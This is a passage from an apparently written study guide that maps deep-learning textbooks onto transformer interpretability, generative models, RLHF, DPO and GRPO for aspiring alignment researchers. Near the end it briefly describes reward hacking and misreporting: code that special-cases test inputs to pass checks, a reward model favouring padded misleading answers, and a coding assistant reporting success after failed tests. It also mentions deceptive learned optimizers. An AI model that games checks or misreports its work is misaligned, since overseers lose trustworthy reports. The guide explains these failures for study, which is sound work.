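| 3 | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 | 2 | 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 14/3 |

The weights in the wrong version don't add up to 1 for any of the three tokens. The mask also fails to block information from later tokens, although every masked weight is still zero. The first token's weight is 1/3 because the calculation divided by a total that includes scores from the second and third tokens' queries. This leak may make the training loss look better than it should.

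Two quick tests catch most of these errors. One is to check that each token's attention weights add up to 1. The other is to change the last token of a text and check that no earlier output changes.

### From the textbooks to the residual stream

Many interpretability researchers use a different description of the same network, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021). The paper treats the running total that passes through the residual connections as the central object and calls it the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a layer can use the results of any earlier layer.

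This description fits pre-norm models, in which the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added. In Prince's version, normalization rescales the total after each addition, so the stream is no longer a plain sum.

The textbooks join the heads' results and then multiply by the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as adding up a separate contribution from each head. Suppose two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The result is (5, 3), which equals 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1). A researcher can therefore study what each head adds to the stream separately. In *Transformer Circuits*, a blog post about the paper, a learner mentions this as an idea that the usual presentation leaves out. In the corrected version of the Bishops' exercise 12.5, readers prove that the two calculations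 are equivalent.

In the Bishops' notation, one head adds

A X W_V W_O

where A is the table of attention weights. A determines which tokens the information moves between, and the product W_V W_O determines what information moves and how it changes. Elhage and colleagues call this product the OV matrix. They similarly combine the query and key matrices into a QK matrix, which determines the scores. For a width of 768, each product has 589,824 entries but passes through a head of width 64, so its *rank* is at most 64, meaning that it can carry only 64 independent numbers. The paper puts matrices on the left of a token's vector, as Prince does, so it has W_O W_V where the Bishops would have W_V W_O. Its table of shapes lists the data with tokens in rows, however, so readers have to work out the orientation of each formula.

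Elhage and colleagues apply these ideas to models with no feedforward layers. A model with one attention layer learns what they call skip-trigrams, such as raising the probability of "mind" after "keep … in". They also use the weights alone to explain an odd mistake. A head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because its QK and OV matrices work independently.

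With two layers, the heads can work together. Suppose a text contains the tokens 7, 3 and later another 7. The model can predict that 3 comes next as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head looks one token back. At the position of the 3, it adds information to the stream that the previous token was 7.
2. In the second layer, another head forms a query from the current 7 and finds the key that contains this information, at the position of the 3.
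3. The second head copies the 3 into the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues call the second head an *induction head*. They tested their explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language can't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. A textbook reader who looked only at the second head's attention weights would see which positions it attends to, but not how it locates them.

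Someone who has finished either textbook chapter still needs to learn four things to follow the paper:

- **Products of matrices and their rank.** Goodfellow and colleagues' chapter on linear algebra is good preparation.
- **Tensor products.** The paper writes a head as A ⊗ W_OV, which means "mix the tokens with A, and change each vector with W_OV". An appendix explains the notation.
- **Path expansion.** If the attention weights stay fixed, two layers act like (1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁, with one term for each route through the network. Two layers of 12 heads give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 routes. In the two-layer model, the routes through two heads contributed little.
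- **Eigenvalues as a sign of copying.** If an OV matrix multiplies some direction by a positive number, the head tends to make tokens it attends to more likely to come next. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. The measure is imperfect, as Elhage and colleagues say themselves.

The correction near the end is also worth reading, because a software error affected the diagram of how heads in the two layers interact. The corrected diagram shows that two induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

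The paper's main limit is that Elhage and colleagues made little progress on feedforward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. *The residual expansion*, a forum post whose author counts the paper among their favourites, criticises the paper for concentrating on heads and the residual stream and leaving out other ideas. The paper is still the best next step after a textbook chapter, because researchers use its vocabulary constantly.

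### What current models add

The basic transformer in the two books is still the right one to learn first, but developers have replaced several parts of it. Public evidence of these changes comes mainly from reports on open models, such as Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) and the DeepSeek-V4 report (2026).

*Rotary positions* have largely replaced position vectors. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, and adds nothing to the tokens. Suppose the angle is 30° per position, and a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation. At positions 5 and 3, they end up 60° apart, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. It is also 0.5 at positions 105 and 103, because only the distance matters. Real models rotate many pairs of entries at different speeds. Prince cites the paper that introduced the method, by Su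 and colleagues (2021), but doesn't explain it. Elhage and colleagues note that rotary positions keep position out of the residual stream, which is useful for interpretability. However, a head then has a different QK matrix for each distance instead of a single one, which is less convenient.

*Grouped-query attention* saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Without sharing, a model of GPT-3's shape stores 2 × 12,288 numbers per token in each of its 96 layers. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 470 gigabytes. In the largest Qwen3 model, 64 query heads share four sets of keys and values, which makes the cache 16 times smaller. Sharing also reduces the number of weights. If the 12 heads of the 768-wide layer above shared four sets, the layer would have 1,572,864 weights, two thirds as many. DeepSeek and some other developers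 save memory by instead storing a compressed vector from which the model can recover the keys and values.

A *mixture of experts* replaces one feedforward layer with many, called experts, and a small *router* that selects a few of them for each token. If the router selects two experts and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 0.75 times the first expert's result plus 0.25 times the second's. The larger gpt-oss model uses four of its 128 experts per layer, so each token passes through about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. Goodfellow and colleagues describe an early form of the idea in section 12.1, while Prince mentions only "sparsely activated modules" in his notes. A researcher studying such a model has to record which experts the router selected, because similar sentences may pass through different parameters.

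Smaller changes are easy to pick up from code. A *gated* feedforward layer uses two matrices to compute two numbers for each hidden unit, applies a smooth variant of ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the two together. In gpt-oss, every other attention layer lets a token attend only to itself and the 127 tokens before it, which saves computation on long texts. Readers will recognize this from Prince's section 12.9, where figure 12.15 shows several such patterns.

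DeepSeek-V4 also replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams and learns how to mix them between layers, a design called *hyper-connections*. This mixing can change a layer's contribution even if no other layer acts on it, so researchers can't treat the stream as the plain sum that Elhage and colleagues describe.

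## Studying generative models

A generative model represents a probability distribution over data and can generate new samples from it. Language models do this for text, but the textbooks' chapters on generative models mostly cover other designs, many developed for images. Those chapters fill 105 pages in the Prince book, 162 in the Goodfellow book and 180 in the Bishop book. Someone who studies only language models needs the parts on likelihood, KL divergence and sampling, and can leave most of the rest until they need it to understand a paper.

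### Maximum likelihood

*Maximum likelihood* training looks for the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability. Suppose the data are ten one-word replies, eight "yes" and two "no", and the model's only parameter is p, its probability of "yes". The probability of all ten replies is p⁸(1 − p)². Products of many probabilities soon become too small for a computer to store, so researchers add logarithms instead:

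log-likelihood = 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p)

If a model gives "yes" probability p, the log-likelihood of ten independent replies, eight of them "yes", is −6.93 at p = 0.5, −5.00 at p = 0.8 and −5.45 at p = 0.9. It is highest at p = 0.8, the share of "yes" in the data. Reversing the sign and dividing by ten gives losses of 0.69, 0.50 and 0.54 per reply. A language model's training loss is the same quantity, averaged over tokens.

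### KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

KL(data‖model) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the replies, with p = 0.5, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. This equals the loss at 0.5 minus the lowest possible loss, 0.69 − 0.50. The lowest possible loss is the *entropy* of the data, which training cannot reduce, so maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(data‖model).

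Swapping P and Q gives a different number. Suppose a collection of pictures is 49.5% cats, 49.5% dogs and 1% blurs. A broad model produces all three equally often, while a narrow one produces 98% cats, 1% dogs and 1% blurs.

| | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow model | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Maximum likelihood favours the broad model because the narrow one gives dogs far too little probability, whereas the reverse divergence favours the narrow model because the broad one produces too many blurs. In chapter 20, *Deep Generative Models*, Goodfellow and colleagues advise choosing the measure to suit the model's purpose. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters in post-training, where developers often penalize a model's divergence from an earlier version.

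### Autoregressive models

An *autoregressive* model computes the probability of a sequence as a product of one probability per item, each conditional on the items before it. If a language model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the text has a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 0.84 per token. To generate text, the model draws the first token, then the second given the first, and so on.

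A table of such probabilities would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 125 trillion rows for the fourth token alone, one for each combination of the first three. *Deep Generative Models* explains how a neural network avoids needing such a table by reusing the same parameters and features, an approach that Bengio helped introduce in 2000. Prince and the Bishops cover autoregressive language models in their transformer chapters instead.

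Likelihoods are comparable only if the models represent the data in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that multiplying a real-valued input by 0.1 raises its likelihood tenfold without improving the model. Comparing language models by loss per token has a similar problem. If a text has a total loss of 12, its loss per token is 3 when a model splits the text into four tokens, but only 2 when a model splits it into six.

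A model can also produce good samples and have a poor likelihood. Goodfellow and colleagues imagine a model trained on cats and dogs that only reproduces its training pictures of dogs. Every sample looks good, but the model gives cats no probability. A model with a good likelihood can likewise produce bad samples. Suppose a model writes gibberish for 99 texts in 100 and otherwise matches a good language model. It gives every text at least a hundredth of the good model's probability, so its total loss on a text is higher by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. An evaluator therefore has to read samples as well as measure the loss.

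### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

Many generative models explain each example x with a *latent variable* z, a quantity that doesn't appear in the data, such as the topic of a text. These models specify a *prior*, p(z), and the likelihood of x for each value of z.

Suppose z is 0 or 1 with prior probability ½ each, and x has likelihood 0.2 if z = 0 and 0.6 if z = 1. Then p(x) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and ln p(x) = −0.916. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior* (the distribution of z once x is known) is 0.1/0.4 = ¼ for z = 0 and ¾ for z = 1.

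With 100 binary latent variables, the sum for p(x) would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, avoids this sum by using a guess q(z) at the posterior:

ELBO = sum over z of q(z) × ln[p(x, z) / q(z)]

Here p(x, z) is the prior times the likelihood, which is 0.1 for z = 0 and 0.3 for z = 1. To see why this is a lower bound, start from Bayes' rule in the form p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), which holds for every z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting ln q(z), and averaging over q gives

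ln p(x) = ELBO + KL(q‖posterior)

Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the ELBO can't exceed ln p(x). With a uniform guess of ½ and ½, the numbers are

- ELBO = ½ ln(0.1/0.5) + ½ ln(0.3/0.5) = −1.060
- KL divergence = ½ ln(0.5/0.25) + ½ ln(0.5/0.75) = 0.144

They add up to −0.916, as they should. If the guess were ¼ and ¾, the gap would disappear.

The Bishops derive the bound this way, and Goodfellow and colleagues' chapter 19, *Approximate Inference*, likewise defines it as the log-likelihood minus a KL divergence. Prince starts from Jensen's inequality, which here means the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the example, the ratios p(x, z)/q(z) are 0.2 and 0.6, so the logarithm of their average is −0.916 and the average of their logarithms is −1.060. His route shows more quickly that a bound exists, and he derives the gap afterwards. His figure 17.6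 is worth studying because it shows how the ELBO can be raised by improving either the guess or the model.

Comparing one model's bound with another's exact log-likelihood can be misleading. A rival model with an exact log-likelihood of −0.95 would look better than the example model, whose bound is −1.060, but the example model's true log-likelihood is higher, at −0.916. Goodfellow and colleagues warn about this in their pages on evaluation.

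### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together. The *encoder* takes an example and outputs the guess q, usually as the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution. The *decoder* turns a value of z back into data. For training, it helps to rewrite the ELBO as

ELBO = average of ln p(x|z) over q − KL(q‖prior)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the guesses close to the prior, so that values of z drawn from the prior produce sensible data. If the prior is a standard normal distribution and the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the KL divergence is ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²) = 0.82.

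Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw of z. The *reparameterization trick* draws ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σε, so the randomness comes only from ε. If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, then z = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. With ε fixed, a small increase in μ raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in σ raises z by 0.4 times that increase, so the encoder gets a gradient.

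VAEs tend to produce blurry images. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew why, and suggested that maximum likelihood might be responsible because it favours broad models. Lecture slides from the University of Washington still gave this explanation in 2026. The explanation can't be complete, because diffusion models also train on a version of the ELBO but produce sharp images.

### Generative adversarial networks

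A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a *generator* that turns random noise into samples and a *discriminator* that estimates the probability that its input came from the training data. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If the samples become indistinguishable from the data, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every input.

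GAN training can easily fail to settle. Goodfellow, who introduced GANs in 2014, illustrates this with two players who each control one number. One changes a to lower the product ab, and the other changes b to raise it. With infinitely small steps, they circle the balance point (0, 0) forever. With gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, starting from (1, 0), they spiral outwards and are 64% further from the balance point after 100 steps.

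A GAN gives no probability for an example, so researchers can't measure its test likelihood. It may also fail to generate some kinds of images in its training data, such as cats.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow turns simple noise into data through a series of reversible steps, which lets researchers calculate exact probabilities. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution and x = 2z + 1. An x of 3 can only come from z = 1, where the density of z is 0.242. Doubling z spreads the same probability over twice the distance, so the density of x at 3 is 0.121.

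With many variables, the stretching factor is the determinant of the Jacobian, the table of how each output changes with each input. Every layer must be reversible and have a determinant that is easy to calculate, which restricts the network's design. Goodfellow and colleagues give the formula but say it may be hard to evaluate. Prince and the Bishops each devote a chapter to layers that make the determinant easy to calculate.

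### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from statistical physics. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2020) produced images that could compete with those from GANs, and Prince bases most of his chapter on that paper.

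The derivation is long, but a single number x = 2 and two noising steps are enough to follow it:

1. **Add noise.** Each step sets zₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × zₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × ε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and z₀ is x. With β = 0.36, a step keeps 0.8 of the old value and adds 0.6ε.
2. **Combine the steps.** The result is zₜ = √αₜ × x + √(1 − αₜ) × ε, where αₜ is the product of all the factors 1 − β so far. Here α₂ = 0.64² = 0.41, so z₂ = 0.64x + 0.77ε. Training can therefore jump to any step directly.
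3. **Reverse a step when x is known.** Going from z₂ back to z₁ normally requires the unknown distribution of the data. During training x is known, and Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for z₁ with a mean of 0.488z₂ + 0.488x. If z₂ is 2, the mean is 1.95.
4. **Apply the ELBO.** It becomes a reconstruction term minus one KL divergence per remaining step, between the distribution from step 3 and the network's prediction. Both are normal, so each divergence reduces to a squared difference between means, apart from constants.
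5. **Predict the noise instead.** If x = 2 and z₂ = 2, the noise must have been 0.94. A network that predicts this number also gives the mean, since 2/0.8 − 0.586 × 0.94 = 1.95.

The final loss is just the squared error in the predicted noise. Each training iteration mixes an example with random noise, in proportions set by a randomly chosen step, and has the network predict the noise. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually adding some fresh noise after each step.

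Readers can easily miss that the ELBO weights the squared error differently at each step, and that the usual loss drops these weights. In Prince's one-dimensional example, with 100 steps and β = 0.03, the weights would make the first step count about 32 times as much as the last. Dropping them shifts the emphasis towards very noisy inputs and means the training loss is no longer an exact bound on the likelihood.

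A diffusion model must handle every noise level. *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) gives this as a main difference from the older denoising autoencoder, which usually learns to remove noise at only one level. The diffusion model receives the noise level as an extra input.

The table compares the five families. The ratings for image quality are Prince's, and he says that people could dispute them.

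| | Probability of an example | Network passes per sample | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | exact | one per token | not rated |
| VAE | lower bound | one | lower |
| GAN | none | one | high |
| Normalizing flow | exact | usually one | lower |
| Diffusion | lower bound | about 50 to 1,000 | high |

A lower bound on a model's log-likelihood can still be informative. Prince cites work from 2021 in which a diffusion model's lower bound on test data was better than the exact log-likelihoods of flows and autoregressive models. The diffusion model's true log-likelihood is at least as good as its bound, so it was also better than theirs.

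### Where Prince and the Bishops differ on diffusion

Both books go through the five steps above with almost the same notation. The Bishops first write the ELBO in a form that needs two random draws in a row, so estimates of it are very noisy. They then rewrite it with the distribution from step 3, which shows readers why that distribution is worth deriving. Prince goes straight to the second form, but his graphs of a one-dimensional example show what every distribution looks like, and he provides four notebooks. *Diffusion Models*, a reader's online notes on the Bishops' chapter, follows their equations closely and is a useful companion.

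The Bishops also explain *score matching*, which Prince covers only in his notes. The score is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the data, so it points towards more probable data. In the example, the score of z₂ = 2 for the known x is −0.94/0.77 = −1.22, which is the noise negated and rescaled, so predicting noise and predicting scores are nearly the same task. The Bishops use this to connect diffusion to differential equations and normalizing flows.

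Prince says more about practical matters, such as using fewer steps and building large images from small ones. Both books cover *guidance*, which steers a sample towards a label or caption. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.5 without the caption and 0.7 with it. A guidance weight of 3 triples the difference, giving 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. According to Prince, too much weight tends to give very good but slightly stereotypical images.

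OVGU AI Lab's *Reading Assignment 10*, from a 2025 university course, makes the Bishops' section on score matching optional but assigns the one on guidance. That is sensible for a first reading. The easiest order is Prince's chapters 17 and 18, then the Bishops' section 20.3 if a paper mentions scores.

The textbooks use α for the product of the factors 1 − β, but many papers use α for a single factor and ᾱ for the product, so readers moving on to papers should check which is meant. Course notes by Bacciu, at the University of Pisa, follow the papers' convention. In the example, α₂ is 0.64 in his notation and 0.41 in the textbooks'. Page 363 of Prince's August 2024 PDF also mistakenly gives the spread of the noise as √(1 − α), where his notation requires the variance, 1 − α, as in his equation 18.8.

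### Boltzmann machines and the older chapters

Goodfellow and colleagues spend pages 645 to 678 on Boltzmann machines. These models give each state x an *energy* E(x) and a probability of

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all states. Suppose two units can each be on or off, and the energy is −ln 3 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Then exp(−E) is 3 for one state and 1 for the other three, Z is 6, and both units are on half the time. With 100 units, Z has about 10³⁰ terms, so training has to rely on approximations. Chapter 18 of the Goodfellow book is about these methods.

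Softmax also divides exponentials by their total, but in a language model that total has only one term for each token in the vocabulary, so readers studying language models can skip the methods for approximating it. Deep belief networks, which are built from Boltzmann machines, had already "mostly fallen out of favor" when Goodfellow and colleagues wrote about them.

VAEs and GANs get only three or four pages each, and diffusion gets one paragraph in a section on other methods. That paragraph describes the 2015 work clearly, including why undoing one small step is easier than recovering the original data at once. Section 20.14, on evaluation, is probably the most useful part of the chapter for an alignment researcher, though it is only about three pages long.

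### What to read for language models

| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book | When to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 128–132 | 56–72 | 37–40 | first |
| KL divergence | 70–74 | 459–461 | 51–53 | first |
| Autoregressive models and sampling | part of 682–701 | 222–225 | 379–388 | first |
| Evaluating generative models | 707–710 | 269–273 | no section | first (Goodfellow) |
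| Latent variables and the ELBO | 623–642 | 326–335 | 485–490, 516–518 | second |
| VAEs | part of 682–701 | 335–342 | 569–577 | second |
| Diffusion | part of 706–707 | 348–367 | 581–603 | for image or diffusion language models |
| Flows | a formula only | 303–320 | 547–558 | for flow matching |
| GANs | part of 682–701 | 275–297 | 533–544 | for image models |
| Boltzmann machines | 645–678 | no section | no section | for older papers |

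The pages marked "first" take a few evenings. Readers who struggle with the ELBO example should study more probability before reading the rest.

### Flow matching and diffusion language models

*Flow matching* trains the continuous flows on pages 554–558 of the Bishop book. Prince mentions the 2022 paper by Lipman and colleagues only in his notes, but developers of image models have since adopted the method. Training draws a straight line from a noise value to a data value, and the network learns to predict the velocity at each point. If the noise is −1 and the data value is 3, the halfway point is 1 and the target is 3 − (−1) = 4. Many lines can cross at the same point, so the network learns their average velocity. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps.

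*Diffusion language models* are trained by hiding tokens instead of adding noise. The hidden share of each text varies randomly, from almost none to all of it, and the network predicts the hidden tokens. BERT is also trained to predict hidden tokens, but only a small, fixed share is hidden, so it isn't trained to write a text from scratch. To generate text, a diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and can fill in several at each step. Prince's notes cite two early papers from 2021 on diffusion for discrete data. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way, with reported results comparable to those of an autoregressive model of similar size.

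A researcher who studies such a model can't get the exact probability of a text by multiplying next-token probabilities and usually has to work with a bound. This makes the ELBO more relevant to language models than it was when Prince and the Bishops finished their books. Chen (2026), a book-length preprint on the mathematics of generative AI, is a more recent option for readers who want to build up from linear algebra, probability and variational inference.

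## Reinforcement learning, interpretability and alignment: what the books contain and what to add

A model trained by maximum likelihood imitates its training text, including the bad parts. Post-training makes good answers more likely, and much of it is reinforcement learning. Prince's is the only one of the three books with a chapter on reinforcement learning, and the only one with a section on alignment. The other two still have useful material for alignment researchers, some of it in chapters that look out of date.

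### Reinforcement learning in Prince's chapter 19

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete.

Prince covers two main families of reinforcement learning methods. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Developers of language models mainly use policy gradients, so pages 388–393 are the ones to study closely.

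The simplest policy gradient method is called REINFORCE. After sampling an answer with reward r, it updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α × r × (gradient of the log-probability of the answer)

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B by applying softmax to two scores. Both scores are 0, so each answer has a probability of ½. A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0. With a learning rate α of 0.2, sampling A raises A's score by 0.2 × 1 × ½ = 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1, which makes A's probability 55%. Sampling B changes nothing, because its reward is 0. How much the model learns from one sample therefore depends on which answer happens to be sampled.

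Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward reduces this noise. With a baseline of 0.5, the average reward, sampling A raises A's score by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.05. Sampling B now counts as a reward of −0.5, which also lowers B's score by 0.05 and raises A's by 0.05. Either sample gives the same update, equal to the average of the two updates without the baseline. Real problems don't cancel this neatly, but the average update never changes as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Prince's problem 19.6 asks for a proof. (His sentence introducing baselines on page 391 has the subtraction the wrong way round, but the formula is right.)

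In *actor-critic* methods, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the future reward from each state, and this prediction serves as the baseline.

The pages on Q-learning can wait, except for two points, one of which is about rare rewards. Prince describes a network that played 49 Atari games about as well as a professional tester, after around 38 days of experience with each game. But it made almost no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are rare.

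The other point, on page 387, is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5. The same can happen when a language model learns to produce whatever an imperfect scoring system rates most highly.

The other two books have no chapter on reinforcement learning, though Goodfellow and colleagues explain REINFORCE in section 20.9.1 as a way to get a gradient through a discrete random choice.

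### From human comparisons to a reward model

Prince's notes on page 398 describe *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Annotators write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token.
2. Annotators compare several of the model's answers, which costs much less than writing new ones. A second transformer, the *reward model*, learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score.
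3. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers with high scores.

This summary is good, but it is only two paragraphs long and has no formulas. Bishop and Bishop mention human feedback only in passing, in section 12.3.5, which covers pre-training and fine-tuning in about four pages.

A reward model usually treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

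where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice the annotators made. If they prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so a score means little by itself, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

The reward model learns what annotators preferred, which may not be what is true or useful. If annotators can't spot a certain kind of mistake, the model can't learn to penalize it from their comparisons.

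### Reward with a KL penalty

In the third step, developers usually don't maximize the score alone. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

The reference is the model as it was before this stage, and β is the penalty weight. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the answers end up with probabilities of 73% and 27%. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker, so the model can move further from where it started. The exponentials are then 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

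It is easy to check that 73% is the best choice when β = 1:

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference gave the better answer a probability of only 10%, that probability would rise to 23% with β = 1, and the worse answer would still be more likely.

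The penalty is useful because the reward model can be wrong. Suppose the reward model gives a padded, misleading answer a reward of 1 and a short, correct one 0. The probability of the correct answer then falls from 50% to 27% with β = 1, and to 12% with the weaker penalty of β = 0.5. The model earns more reward while doing the task worse. The penalty limits this damage, but it equally limits the improvement when the reward model is right.

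The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(model‖reference) is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that the reference would never produce, but increases relatively little if the model drops some of the reference's answers. RLHF may therefore narrow the range of answers a model produces, as with the narrow picture model in the previous section.

Prince's account of RLHF leaves out the KL penalty, and readers can easily confuse it with a limit he does describe. His notes on page 397 explain that *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, clips the loss to keep each update small. With a typical setting, if a token had a probability of 0.5 before an update, raising it past 0.6 brings no further gain. Many small updates can still move the model far from the reference, and the KL penalty limits that total distance.

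### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(model probability / reference probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts the remaining difference into the formula for human preferences and trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

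loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(chosen ratio) − ln(rejected ratio)])

Here σ(z) means 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and each ratio is an answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. In the example with β = 1, the final ratios are 0.73/0.5 and 0.27/0.5. Their logarithms are 0.38 and −0.62. These differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two rewards, even though the calculation used only probabilities.

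The loss depends only on the gap between the ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each have a probability of 10% under the reference, and training lowers those probabilities to 8% and 2%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The total probability of all other answers grows from 80% to 90%, and this comparison gives no information about whether those answers are any good.

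DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it resembles the *offline* reinforcement learning in Prince's section 19.7, where an agent learns from records of past behaviour. Prince warns in his notes that offline methods can greatly overestimate how good actions are when they differ from those in the records, so someone using DPO should test the model on fresh answers as well as on the comparisons.

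### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing an arithmetic result with the known one or by running tests on code. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so no reward model is needed. This approach, often called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, has driven much of the progress in "reasoning" models since 2024.

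DeepSeek's version, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets the correct answer, 408, once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.25, gives 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO usually then divides these values by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's value, so the update makes all the steps that led to 408 more likely, including any that were wrong or useless.

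Readers of Prince already know most of GRPO, because on page 392 he suggests the average return as a baseline. GRPO calculates this average separately for each question and needs no critic.

If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the same problem as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With 64 samples, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success, but one that solves it once in a million attempts will almost never get a reward. Pre-training matters because it makes occasional success possible.

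A check can also be an imperfect measure of what developers want. Code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs passes every test without solving the problem. An alignment researcher has to ask what unintended behavior could earn the reward, whether the reward comes from a person, a reward model or a program.

### What Prince's ethics chapter says about alignment

*Deep Learning and Ethics* (LaCroix and Prince, 2023), a free draft of Prince's chapter 21, starts with the problem of matching an AI system's objectives to human values. It gives three reasons this is hard: people can't easily define their values, those values are difficult to turn into a training objective, and the model may not learn to pursue that objective.

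They call the mismatch between the loss function and what people want the *outer alignment problem*. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may draw many games instead of winning them. The padded answer that a reward model scores too highly is another example.

In the chapter, the inner alignment problem is that the loss is right but the model still goes wrong, which includes cases where training did not find the best parameters. Alignment researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which the chapter cites, discusses trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, and whether that goal matches the one they were trained on. A reader who knows only the broader definition will misunderstand some arguments about deceptive models.

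The chapter's most useful idea comes from economics, where a *principal*, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an *agent*, such as a manager. Conflicts can arise because the agent has the wrong objectives or knows something the principal doesn't. LaCroix and Prince treat bias and machine ethics as problems of wrong objectives, and transparency and explainability as problems of unequal information. If the user sees only a coding assistant's report, an assistant that reports success after its tests failed is exploiting unequal information.

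The comparison has limits. A manager already has their own interests when hired, and the owner can use pay to influence what the manager does. Training produces a model's objectives, so it isn't clear which of the economists' remedies would apply to models.

LaCroix and Prince distinguish three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm, knowing the code that runs it, and knowing everything about a particular run, including the hardware and training data. OpenAI published GPT-3's design but not its code or parameters, so outsiders had only the first kind.

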